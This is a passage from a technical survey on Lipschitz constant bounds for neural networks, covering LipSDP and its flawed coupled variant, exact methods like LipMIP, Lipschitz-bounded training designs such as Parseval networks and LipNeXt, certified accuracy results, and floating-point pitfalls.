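(e₁ + e₂)² + 2e₁(d − e₁) + 2e₂(−d − e₂) = d² − (d − e₁ + e₂)²,

which never exceeds d². So ρ = 1 works, and LipSDP gives the exact constant.

LipSDP doesn't use the biases, so, like the product bound, it gives a bound of 2 for ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1), whose Lipschitz constant is 1.

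### Accuracy and running time

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants. LipSDP-Neuron has one weight per unit, as above. LipSDP-Layer has one weight per layer, which makes it faster but looser. LipSDP-Network adds weights for pairs of units and was meant to be the most accurate.

A network with layers diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) and a ReLU between them shows how much the choice between LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer can matter. The product bound is 100 and the true constant is 1. LipSDP-Neuron returns 1 because it allows a different weight for each unit (here 0.01 and 100). LipSDP-Layer uses the same weight for both units and returns about 50.

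On digit networks with five hidden layers, Fazlyab and colleagues found that LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and another earlier method. They also concluded that the true constants were very close to what they call the naive lower bound, the spectral norm of the product of all the weight matrices. For a ReLU network, this norm is not always a lower bound. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but its weight matrices multiply to 2. The norm is the network's slope when every unit is active, and in some networks no input activates every unit. Large enough biases would activate them all, so any valid bound that ignores biases must be at least as large as this norm. A LipSDP bound close to the norm is therefore nearly the tightest possible from the weights alone, but the network's true constant may be smaller.

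The product bound takes a fraction of a second on networks of this size. On networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 units, 28 seconds with 1,000 and 12 minutes with 3,000. LipSDP-Layer took about 8 minutes with 3,000 units. Fazlyab and colleagues split a network with 500 layers of 100 units each into pieces of five layers, bounded each piece and multiplied the bounds. This took 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 with LipSDP-Layer, but the multiplication reintroduces some of the looseness of the product bound.

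The advantage also shrinks when perturbations are measured in the maximum norm, because LipSDP's Euclidean bound must then be multiplied by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for MNIST. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made this conversion for small networks with 16 inputs. With 32 units per hidden layer, the product bound was 24.3, LipSDP gave 21.5 after 11 seconds, and the exact local constant was 12.1. With 128 units per layer, LipSDP had not produced a bound after 1,000 seconds.

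### The coupled variant was not an upper bound

LipSDP-Network rests on a false lemma. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, published a counterexample about a year after LipSDP appeared. Their network has one input and two tanh units:

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

Between −π/2 and π/2 it closely follows the cosine, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. LipSDP-Network accepts any positive number, however small, as an upper bound on that slope.

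The variant assumes that the slope limits also apply to the difference between two units. If their inputs change by d₁ and d₂ and their outputs by e₁ and e₂, it requires

(e₁ − e₂) · ((d₁ − d₂) − (e₁ − e₂)) ≥ 0.

In the counterexample, both units receive x with the same weight, so d₁ = d₂ and the requirement becomes −(e₁ − e₂)² ≥ 0. This holds only if both outputs always change by the same amount, which would make the network constant because it outputs the difference between the units. But the biases put the two units at different points on the tanh curve, where the slopes differ.

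The requirement also fails for ReLU. Suppose one unit's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. The first output stays at 0 and the second rises by 1. The difference in inputs grows by 0.5 while the difference in outputs falls by 1, which would be a slope of −2. (Pauli and colleagues' version of this check prints the value −2 for the full quadratic expression, where the arithmetic gives −3. Either value violates the lemma, which says the expression is never negative.)

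The mistake is in one step of the proof by Fazlyab and colleagues. They first show that the pairwise requirement holds when the same function, with value 0 at 0, acts on every unit's input. They then apply this result to the change in each unit's output as its input moves away from a starting point. But that change is a different function for each starting point, even if all the units use the same activation.

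LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer don't use pairs, so they and the comparison on digit networks remain valid. Pauli and colleagues restated the theorem for diagonal T only, and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses that version. The error is more serious than CLEVER's occasional overestimates of a radius, because Weng and colleagues called CLEVER an estimate, while LipSDP-Network came with a theorem. Its results also looked plausible because they nearly matched the naive lower bound, which seemed to show that they were tight.

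### Faster semidefinite methods

Most of LipSDP's computation comes from the size of its matrix, which grows with every layer. Each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours, so most blocks of the matrix are zero. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses this pattern to replace the large constraint with several smaller ones without losing accuracy. Its formulation allows T to have nonzero entries near the diagonal as well as on it, but Pauli and colleagues' corrected theorem covers only the diagonal case.

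*ECLipsE* (2024) works through the network one layer at a time. It carries forward a matrix that summarises the layers so far, chooses the next layer's weights λ, and calculates the final bound from the last layer. For networks of equal width, the computation it needs grows in proportion to the depth, while LipSDP's grows with the fourth power of the depth. Choosing the weights layer by layer can miss the best combination, but any admissible choice gives a valid bound.

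A fast version, ECLipsE-Fast, bounded the Lipschitz constant of a network with 50 layers of 1,000 units in 15.63 seconds. Fazlyab and colleagues' largest test had the same total number of units, but in more and narrower layers. The more accurate version still solves a semidefinite program for each layer, and it failed on 50-layer networks once the width reached 300 units.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) extends the approach to local constants. Over a small region, many units are always on or always off, so their slopes are known exactly and the constraints become tighter. Its most accurate version solves small semidefinite programs, and its faster ones use direct formulas. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), the memory that ECLipsE needs doesn't grow with depth, and newer variants often give tighter bounds than ECLipsE-Fast. Scaling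 to wide layers remains difficult. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, which also speeds up LipSDP, notes that methods of this kind generally scale much less well than the product bound.

### Exact local constants

For small ReLU networks, Jordan and Dimakis use LipMIP, a mixed-integer program, to compute the exact steepest slope in a region. Such a program maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1.

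LipMIP gives every undecided ReLU unit a variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. One set of constraints reproduces the network's calculation from input to output, so that only activation patterns that occur in the region are allowed. A second set reproduces the calculation of the gradient from output to input. There, each unit multiplies the slope s arriving from the later layers by a. A product of two variables isn't linear, but if s lies between l and u, with l ≤ 0 ≤ u, four inequalities pin down y = s · a:

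y ≥ s − u(1 − a), y ≤ s − l(1 − a), y ≥ l · a, y ≤ u · a.

If a is 1, the first two constraints force y to equal s, and if a is 0, the last two force y to be 0. The solver then maximises the sum norm of the gradient, which gives the local constant for perturbations measured in the maximum norm. Maximising the gradient's largest absolute entry instead gives the constant for the sum norm.

Software can compute the wrong slope at a ReLU's kink. For example, 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but common software assigns ReLU a slope of 0 at its kink and so reports a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis prove that a random choice of weights and biases would almost never produce a network in which this kind of error can occur.

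The inequalities printed in the LipMIP paper for deciding whether a unit is on would also exclude some valid inputs. For example, if a unit's input can range from −3 to 1, an input of −2 satisfies neither setting of a. A program that excluded such inputs could miss the steepest slope. The error is probably only in the text, because LipMIP and LipBaB, a separate exact method, both gave a Lipschitz constant of 12.13 on a small network tested by Shi and colleagues.

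Jordan and Dimakis used the exact values to measure the errors of the other methods. They tested their small networks for handwritten 1s and 7s in balls of radius 0.1 in the maximum norm. They also tested networks of similar size, trained on synthetic data with ten inputs, over the whole input range from 0 to 1. The table gives the average error in the estimated constant.

| Method | Time, digits | Error, digits | Error, synthetic data |
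|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 sampled gradients | 0.33 s | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | 20.6 s | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | 69.2 s | exact | exact |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP | 0.23 s | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | 0.002 s | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP-Network | 20.6 s | +114% | +39% |
| SeqLip | 0.02 s | +120% | +99% |
| Product bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | +997% |

On the digit networks, CLEVER's estimate of the constant was 37% too low on average. Dividing a margin by a constant that is 37% too low makes the radius 59% too large. On the synthetic data, CLEVER's estimate was too high on average.

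The linear relaxation lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which always gives an upper bound. It and Fast-Lip do well in the small balls, where many units are fixed. Over the larger region they do worse than LipSDP, even though LipSDP's bound covers every input. But Jordan and Dimakis ran LipSDP-Network, the variant that relies on the false lemma, and listed it as a proven upper bound. The problem isn't visible in their table because the variant's average was above the exact value in both tests.

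The errors also depend on network size. When Jordan and Dimakis widened networks with two inputs, the exact constant rose only slightly, while the errors of the fast methods kept growing. Adding depth raised the constants much more than adding width did.

Of the training methods tested, adversarial training lowered the exact constant most, while a penalty on the squared weights gave a higher constant than training with no penalty. The second result is surprising because small weights keep the product bound low.

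The time needed for exact computation grows quickly. Jordan and Dimakis note that the solver can stop early and still return a valid upper bound, but this may save little time. On one set of random networks, the exact answer took 363 seconds, and a bound within 10% of it took 356. Stopping at the loosest setting cut the time to 133 seconds, but the bound was 92% too high. On a network with 128 units per hidden layer, Shi and colleagues stopped LipMIP after 1,000 seconds and got a bound of 457, compared with a product bound of 49.

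More classes require more computation, because each competing class has its own cross-Lipschitz constant. For networks with 100 classes, Jordan and Dimakis replaced the separate calculations with one that covers all competing classes. The single calculation was about 16 times faster, but the resulting constant was nearly five times as large.

### Whether the hardness result survives

Jordan and Dimakis assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since been refuted, to prove that no efficient algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant, even within factors that grow almost as fast as the network's size. Luo and colleagues repeated the theorem with the same assumption in their July 2026 review. Although the assumption is false, the proof needs only P ≠ NP.

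The proof uses the problem of finding the largest set of points in a graph such that no two are connected. Jordan and Dimakis build a network with one input and one hidden unit per point. A point's unit turns on only if the point's input is close to 1 or above and all its neighbours' inputs are close to −1 or below, so the units of two connected points can never be on together. Each unit that is on can add 1 to the gradient's sum norm, so the network's steepest slope equals the size of the largest set. Approximating that size within such large factors is itself NP-hard, so the result does not need the hypothesis.

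Froese and colleagues show that computing the Lipschitz constant for the sum norm takes only polynomial time if the network is input-convex, meaning that its design guarantees that the output is a convex function of the input.

### Branch and bound on larger networks

Shi and colleagues aimed for tight upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of larger networks instead of exact values. They treated the gradient calculation as a second network attached to the first and bounded it with linear relaxation, the technique behind Fast-Lin.

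The difficult step is again the multiplication by an undecided unit. Suppose the slope J from the later layers lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and the unit multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1. RecurJac, the improved version of Fast-Lip, bounds the result only by the constants −1.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues bound it by two sloping lines, 0.5J − 0.75 and 0.5J + 0.75, so at J = 0 the result must lie between −0.75 and 0.75. Because the lines still depend on J, contributions that cancel elsewhere in the network can also cancel in the bound. Shi and colleagues prove that no other pair of lines is tighter.

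If time allows, they add branch and bound, which splits undecided units into on and off cases, as α,β-CROWN does. At each step, it splits the case with the largest bound. The largest bound among the remaining cases is always valid for the whole ball, so the search can stop at any time.

They averaged the local constants of the score vector over 100 test images per network, in the maximum norm. Only the two MNIST results include branch and bound.

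| Network | Product bound | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 397 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,459 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 1.71 million | 79,275 | 18,638 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million |
| TinyImageNet, 4 layers | 1.51 million | 24,032 | 4,557 |
| TinyImageNet, 6 layers | 87.1 million | 714,189 | 25,096 |

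On the six-layer network for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the product bound is at least 3,400 times the average local constant, so most of the bound's size comes from the method used to compute it. Calculating the local constant took a little over two minutes per image.

Branch and bound lowered the Lipschitz bound for the fully connected MNIST network from 688 to 397 in under a minute. In the same time, it lowered the bound for the convolutional network by only 0.3%, from 5,473 to 5,459, presumably because a minute of splitting settles only a small share of the undecided units.

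These improvements don't yet make the certificates useful for photographs. If L is the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector in the maximum norm, the certified radius is the margin divided by 2L. With a margin of 10, the fully connected MNIST network gets a radius of 0.013, about three steps of brightness in an 8-bit image. The six-layer TinyImageNet network gets 0.0002, a twentieth of a step if its pixel values run from 0 to 1. The true local constants of the larger networks are unknown, so the method may account for part of the shortfall.

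Other researchers have continued to seek exact constants for small networks. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) compute an upper bound by semidefinite programming and give a test that can confirm the bound is exact. Their programs become intractable with hundreds of ReLU units, so they first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the input. Splittgerber extends LipBaB from ReLU to all piecewise linear activations and suggests using it to check faster methods or to certify small models that handle sensitive data.

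### What an exact constant leaves out

Even an exact local constant gives only a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion. Suppose the input is a single number, currently 0, and the lead of the predicted class is

g(x) = 1 + x + 9 · ReLU(x − 0.1).

The lead falls with slope 1 to the left and reaches zero at x = −1. It only rises to the right, with slope 1 up to x = 0.1 and slope 10 after that. The minimum adversarial distortion is therefore 1.

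A ball of radius 0.1 has a local constant of exactly 1, but it can't certify anything beyond its edge. Any larger ball includes part of the steep stretch, so its exact constant is 10 and the ratio is 1/10. The best certified radius is therefore 0.1, a tenth of the true distance. Combining the constants of growing balls, as RecurJac allows, raises it only to 0.19. The constant depends on how steep the function is, but not on whether the function rises or falls, or whether the steep part lies between the input and the boundary.

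A mixed-integer program can avoid this loss by searching directly for the closest input with a different label. This search requires constraints only for the network's own calculation, whereas LipMIP also requires them for the gradient. The direct search is therefore the simpler program for certifying a single image on a network small enough for LipMIP, and it gives the exact distance. The Lipschitz constant is more useful for statements about a whole region, because it can be computed once and then bounds how far the scores can differ between any two inputs there.

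## Networks trained so that the product bound certifies

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that training could penalise the norm of each layer. If this produced a network whose product bound was both small and close to its true Lipschitz constant, the product bound, the easiest available bound to compute, would be enough to certify it. Certified radii of a useful size came about five years later.

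### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, supplied the algorithm and the experiments that the 2013 paper lacked. They keep the rows of every hidden layer's weight matrix W nearly orthonormal, meaning that each row has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. All singular values of W are then close to 1, and so is its spectral norm. After each ordinary training step, they correct the matrix:

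W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This step turns a singular value s into (1 + β)s − βs³, which raises values below 1 and lowers values above 1. With β = 0.0003, the value used for the CIFAR networks, a singular value of 2 becomes 1.9982. The correction is tiny, but training repeats it tens of thousands of times. Cisse and colleagues also replace the sum of two branches in a residual network with a weighted average, because a sum can double the Lipschitz constant.

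On CIFAR-10, Cisse and colleagues' network classified 96.28% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.63% for an ordinary network. Under an attack with perturbations about a hundredth of the image's length, the figures were 81.76% and 76.62%. But the attack took only one gradient step, and they gave no certified radii. The correction only brings the norms close to 1, so certifying the network would still require computing them.

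Tsuzuku and colleagues later tested the idea with the stronger Carlini–Wagner attack on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The table gives the accuracy of a 16-layer residual network at several Euclidean perturbation sizes, with their own method, Lipschitz-margin training, in the last column.

| Perturbation size | Weight decay | Parseval | Lipschitz-margin training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.31% | 98.30% | 96.38% |
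| 0.2 | 72.38% | 71.35% | 86.90% |
| 0.5 | 20.98% | 17.92% | 55.11% |
| 1.0 | 2.02% | 0.94% | 17.69% |

The Parseval network did slightly worse than one trained with plain weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each unit's output according to its typical spread. If training shrinks the weights before such a layer, the layer scales the result back up, so the constraint on the weights has no effect.

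### Putting the certificate into the loss

Lipschitz-margin training includes the batch normalisation layers in the bound and trains the network directly to meet the condition for certification. The user chooses a radius c. Before computing the loss for a training image, the program adds √2 · c · L to the score of every wrong class, where L is the current layer-by-layer bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The correct class still has the highest score only if the original margin exceeds √2 · c · L, which is the condition for a certified radius of c.

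If c is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless. Tsuzuku and colleagues describe their method as interpolating between this function and the steep one that ordinary training would find.

On a small digit network, the method raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. This exceeds 0.97, the median distance at which an attack found adversarial examples for the ordinarily trained network. A certified radius above 1 rules out every attack that changes a single pixel, since no pixel can change by more than 1.

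Much of the improvement came from the bound becoming tighter. It was about 40 times the steepest slope a search found in the ordinary network, and 1.42 times in the retrained one. The search may have missed steeper slopes, so the bound could be tighter than these ratios suggest in both networks. For the retrained network, the median ratio of attack distance to certified radius was 1.72. The corresponding ratio for AlexNet in 2013 was about 280,000.

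The guarantees were much weaker on the SVHN network, where more than half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029. With a stronger setting and a small change to the architecture, the median radius rose above 0.08, but accuracy fell to 86%.

### An output for inputs that cannot be certified

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the certificate into the network as an extra class, written ⊥. Networks of this kind go by the name GloRo. If class j has the highest score, and Kᵢ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the score yᵢ, the score of ⊥ at radius ε is

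the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) · ε over all classes i other than j.

Suppose the two highest scores are 5 and 3 and both Lipschitz constants are 1. At radius 0.5, the score of ⊥ is 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4, which is below 5, so the network answers with its top class and the answer is certified. At radius 1.58, the score of ⊥ is 6.16, which is above 5, so the network declines to answer. Leino and colleagues also give a tighter version using the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores.

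The network can be trained with the usual loss by treating ⊥ as a class that is never the right answer, so it incurs a penalty for every image it misclassifies or cannot certify. Certification then takes hardly more computation than an ordinary prediction, because the constants depend only on the weights and need computing only once. On MNIST, Leino and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 63% at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, several percentage points above earlier methods. They computed the norms by power iteration, which can slightly underestimate them.

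### Do local bounds help during training?

All of these methods use global constants, which Hein and Andriushchenko had considered too coarse for deep networks. Leino and colleagues respond by proving that if a local constant certifies every point in a finite set at radius ε, then another classifier exists that makes the same predictions on those points and whose global constant certifies them all at the same radius.

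The proof constructs this classifier. Two certified points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart, so a boundary halfway between them is more than ε from either. The new score is the distance to that boundary. Its slope is 1 wherever the slope is defined, and the score is larger than ε at every point in the set.

In the earlier one-input example, the lead 2 − 10 · ReLU(x − 1) has a global constant of 10, which certified a distance of only 0.2 at x = 0. The function 1.2 − x has the same boundary but a constant of 1, so it certifies the full distance of 1.2. Brau and colleagues call networks designed so that their score equals the distance to the boundary signed distance classifiers.

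The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a function, or that the product bound will be close to the function's true Lipschitz constant. Huang and colleagues therefore trained with local bounds. For each image, they found the units whose output was constant throughout the ball, deleted the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices, and multiplied the spectral norms of what remained. To make more units constant, they capped each ReLU at a learned upper limit and added a loss term that pushed the ReLU inputs below zero or above the cap. In their trained networks, they could delete more than 45% of the rows and columns.

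On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, training with a local Lipschitz bound gave a certified accuracy of 54.3% with ReLU and 60.7% with MaxMin, an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs. The local bound needs a separate set of power iterations for every image. In the same year, networks with orthogonal layers and only a global bound reached 61.4% and 62.6% at that radius, according to figures that Hu and colleagues collected. The architectures differ, so these results don't isolate the effect of local versus global bounds, but using only a global bound was evidently not a large disadvantage.

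### Why layers that preserve length make the bound tight

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Orthogonal layers therefore scale every direction equally, leaving no stretching for a later layer to undo.

The activation function must also preserve length. ReLU discards part of a perturbation whenever a unit is off, whereas MaxMin only reorders pairs of numbers, turning (3, 5) into (5, 3), so the vector's length stays the same. If all layers before the last are square orthogonal matrices with length-preserving activations between them, the gradient of one class's lead over another is the difference between two rows of the final matrix, rotated but not stretched. Its length is therefore the same at every input where the gradient exists, and a bound that uses this row difference is exact. The certified radius may still be smaller than the true distance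 to the decision boundary, since the gradient can change direction along the way.

Holding only the largest singular value at 1 isn't enough to make the product bound tight. The earlier layers diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) together leave every input unchanged. Dividing each by its spectral norm of 10 gives diag(1, 0.01) and diag(0.01, 1), whose product bound is 1. But together these layers shrink every input by a factor of 100, so the bound is still 100 times too large. *LipSSD* (2026), which describes an object detector with norm-1 layers, gives a related reason for keeping all the singular values near 1, namely that small ones weaken the gradients used in training.

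### Building layers with norm 1

Researchers have found many ways to guarantee the norm instead of merely encouraging it. Most of them pass freely trainable numbers through a formula whose output is always an acceptable matrix. Brau and colleagues list about ten, including these:

- Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) divide each column of the matrix by a number that reflects its overlap with all the columns. This turns both diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) into the identity, so the slack in the example disappears.
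- Cayley layers start from a matrix A whose entries change sign when mirrored across the diagonal, and compute (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, A has one free number t, and the result is a rotation through twice the angle whose tangent is t. Training can set t to anything.
- BRONet, from 2025, builds its matrices from reflections.

Cayley layers and BRONet handle convolutions by applying their formulas to the same kind of small per-frequency matrices that Szegedy and colleagues used to measure AlexNet's norms. The drawback is that every layer then needs a Fourier transform and its inverse.

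In LipNeXt, Hu and colleagues avoid both the formula and the convolutions. Their optimiser starts from orthogonal matrices and multiplies each one by a small rotation at every update, so it stays orthogonal. They approximate the rotation with the first few terms of a series and remove the accumulated error once per pass through the data. They also prove that a filter acting on a single channel, with stride 1 and edges that wrap around, preserves length only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image, and flips its sign if the entry is −1. LipNeXt therefore mixes information from neighbouring pixels by shifting some of its channels by one pixel between orthogonal matrices. It doesn't use attention, the central operation of transformers, which in its standard form has no finite Lipschitz constant.

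With L fixed at 1, training only has to produce margins, and these can be small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 was enough to eliminate it. A norm-1 network had a certified radius of 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34. The loss function determines how the available margin is distributed across images. BRONet's loss, for example, gives less weight to images that already exceed the target comfortably, so training can focus on the others.

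### Can such networks express enough?

In 2018, Huster and colleagues doubted that penalising the product bound could achieve much. They showed that a plain ReLU network computing the absolute value has a product bound of at least 2, although the function's Lipschitz constant is 1. The certified radius is therefore at most half of what the true constant would give. Halving the network's output can lower the bound to 1, but it also halves the margin, so the radius doesn't change.

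Their experiments supported the same conclusion. They trained a digit classifier with 500 hidden units and a penalty on the product bound. Strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified region at first, then stopped helping, while accuracy on unaltered images kept falling. Adding layers helped only mildly in the Euclidean norm. The certificates were as limited on the training images as on the test images, which suggests that the networks were too inflexible rather than that they had memorised their data.

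Huster and colleagues proved that if images of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies all of them correctly and certifies each at radius c/2. The function equals 1 or −1 at each image, depending on its class, and moves linearly toward 0 with distance from the image. It would probably generalise badly to new images, but it shows that a small constant is compatible with a robust decision boundary. Rather than abandon Lipschitz constants, they wanted a family of networks that could represent any such function with a tight bound.

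A network with sorting activations can compute |x| by mapping x to the pair (x, −x), sorting it into (|x|, −|x|), and keeping the first entry. Each step has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the maximum norm, so the product bound is 1. The bound is also 1 in the Euclidean norm if the weights are 1/√2 and the output combines both entries. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved that networks of this kind can approximate every Lipschitz function with a single output. Their result is for the maximum norm, and Brau and colleagues caution that it doesn't carry over immediately to the Euclidean norm, which most certified networks use. LipNeXt applies the absolute value directly as the activation for some of its units.

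ReLU can also do the job if the layer has a shortcut. The function

x − 2 · ReLU(x)

equals −|x|. Adding the constants of the two terms would give 1 + 2 = 3, but the slope of the whole expression is always 1 or −1, so a bound that treats the layer as one unit gives 1. Brau and colleagues report that Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that norm-1 ReLU networks with shortcuts can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region. This too covers only a single output, and the question is still open for a whole vector of scores.

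So the objection holds for plain chains of matrices and ReLUs, but not for the designs that have replaced them. It is less certain whether training uses the extra flexibility. Kuang and colleagues trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 to compress and reconstruct digits. A MaxMin network that compressed each image to 32 numbers had the same error as principal component analysis, the best possible linear method.

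### Making the plain product bound tight

Kuang and colleagues see less need for elaborate layers if training penalises the product bound itself. For deep linear networks that compute the identity, they prove that the product bound is smallest exactly when it equals the network's true Lipschitz constant. A large network can usually compute almost the same function with many different weights, and a penalty can steer training towards weights for which the bound is close to the true constant. This is their explanation for why Leino and colleagues saw the bound tighten during training.

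They also replace ReLU with an activation that outputs both the cosine and the sine of its input. The squares of the two slopes always add up to 1, so the activation preserves the length of small perturbations. The product bound ignores biases, and this activation makes them unnecessary, because a shifted sine wave is a weighted sum of a sine and a cosine. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is always zero. Writing the second term as −sin(x) moves the shift into the weights, which then cancel, so the bound is also zero.

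Kuang and colleagues compared six methods on MNIST under ten limits on the product bound, from 10 to 100. Their own method had the lowest training loss at the seven loosest limits, but a ReLU design with shortcuts did better at the three tightest. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% throughout.

They report no certified accuracy, and a lower loss at a looser limit doesn't mean larger certificates. As a rough guide, a loss of p corresponds to a margin of ln(1/p). At a limit of 100, their loss of 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ suggests a margin of about 19 and a radius of 0.13. At a limit of 10, the ReLU design's loss of 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ suggests a smaller margin of about 8 but a larger radius of 0.57. The new method therefore has its clearest advantage at looser limits, where the certificates are probably smallest.

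### Certified accuracy in 2026

Hu and colleagues report the highest certified accuracy among recent Lipschitz-bounded networks. The table shows how certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has changed at Euclidean radii of 36/255 (0.14), 72/255 (0.28) and 108/255 (0.42).

| Network | Parameters | Unaltered images | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
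| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt with generated images (2026) | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

AOL is still ahead of the larger networks at the largest radius when none of them uses extra data, but it misclassifies more than a quarter of the unaltered images. Making LipNeXt bigger raised its ordinary accuracy but eventually lowered its certified accuracy, until Hu and colleagues added training images from a generative model. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so further gains of the same size will require more and more data.

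The best LipNeXt results on harder datasets are lower:

| Dataset | Unaltered images | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, with generated images | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
| TinyImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% | – |
| ImageNet, trained for radius 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, trained for radius 1 | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

The ImageNet networks have two billion parameters. The previous best Lipschitz-bounded network in Hu and colleagues' comparison certified 14.2% at radius 1. The advantage is smaller at radius 0.14, where a BRONet with 86 million parameters reached 40.7% with the help of generated images.

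### The cost in accuracy and the size of the radii

Certified networks are still less accurate on ordinary images than standard networks. The standard networks that Cisse and colleagues trained in 2017 classified 95.63% of CIFAR-10 and 79.70% of CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with LipNeXt's 92.7% and 63.6%. On ImageNet, LipNeXt's 57.0% is slightly below the 59.3% that Krizhevsky and colleagues reported in 2012 for a single AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters and no protection. Training for the larger radius lowers accuracy by another 16 points.

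The radii are also small. A Euclidean distance of 0.14 allows one colour value of one pixel to change by 36 of its 255 brightness steps. Spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it allows each value to change by about two thirds of a step. On an image of AlexNet's input size, it allows less than a tenth of a step per value, and even a radius of 1 allows only about two thirds.

The radius of 0.14 is still some 16,000 times larger than in 2013, when the product bound gave AlexNet a radius of about 0.000009 for a confident prediction. But the certified radii on ImageNet remain well below the average distance that the attacks of 2013 needed, which was roughly 2.5 if the published distortion is per pixel.

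Certified accuracy may also understate how robust these networks are. *LiST* (2026) treats it as a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, with accuracy under attack as the upper bound. The classes are also far enough apart to allow much larger certified radii. Huster and colleagues found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. By their argument, a classifier with a certified radius of 2.29 exists for those images, about 16 times the radius at which LipNeXt certifies 81.7% of the test set.

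## Lipschitz certificates under floating-point arithmetic

The theorems behind these certificates concern real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. In the 2018 note on CLEVER, Goodfellow therefore argued that a function on a digital computer is either constant or not Lipschitz, because its output can change only in jumps, however small.

A computer has only finitely many possible inputs, so a largest ratio of output change to input change does exist, but it is far too large to use. For example, the function x + 1 has Lipschitz constant 1. In single precision (float32), which keeps 24 significant binary digits, the computed sum is 1 at x = 2⁻²⁴ and 1 + 2⁻²³ at the next larger float32 number. The input changes by 2⁻⁴⁷ and the output by 2⁻²³, so the slope between the two points is 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

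### A small example

Just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, single precision can store only even numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ therefore gives 0 in single precision, but 1 in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits. The order of operations also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

This is enough to break a certificate. Suppose a network has one input x and two scores:

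first class: ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴
second class: 0.5.

In exact arithmetic, the first score is x for any input of ordinary size, so the lead is x − 0.5 and its Lipschitz constant is 1. At x = 1.5 the lead is 1, which gives a certified radius of 1. The certified region includes x = 1, where the exact scores are 1 and 0.5. But in single precision the first score at x = 1 is 0, so the network predicts the second class. Rounding also raises the first score at x = 1.5 to 2, which increases the lead there from 1 to 1.5.

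In this example, the certifier's computation is correct, and the error comes entirely from rounding in the network. A certifier can also introduce errors if it rounds or stops early while computing a norm or a radius, and those errors need a different remedy.

### Errors in the certifier's own arithmetic

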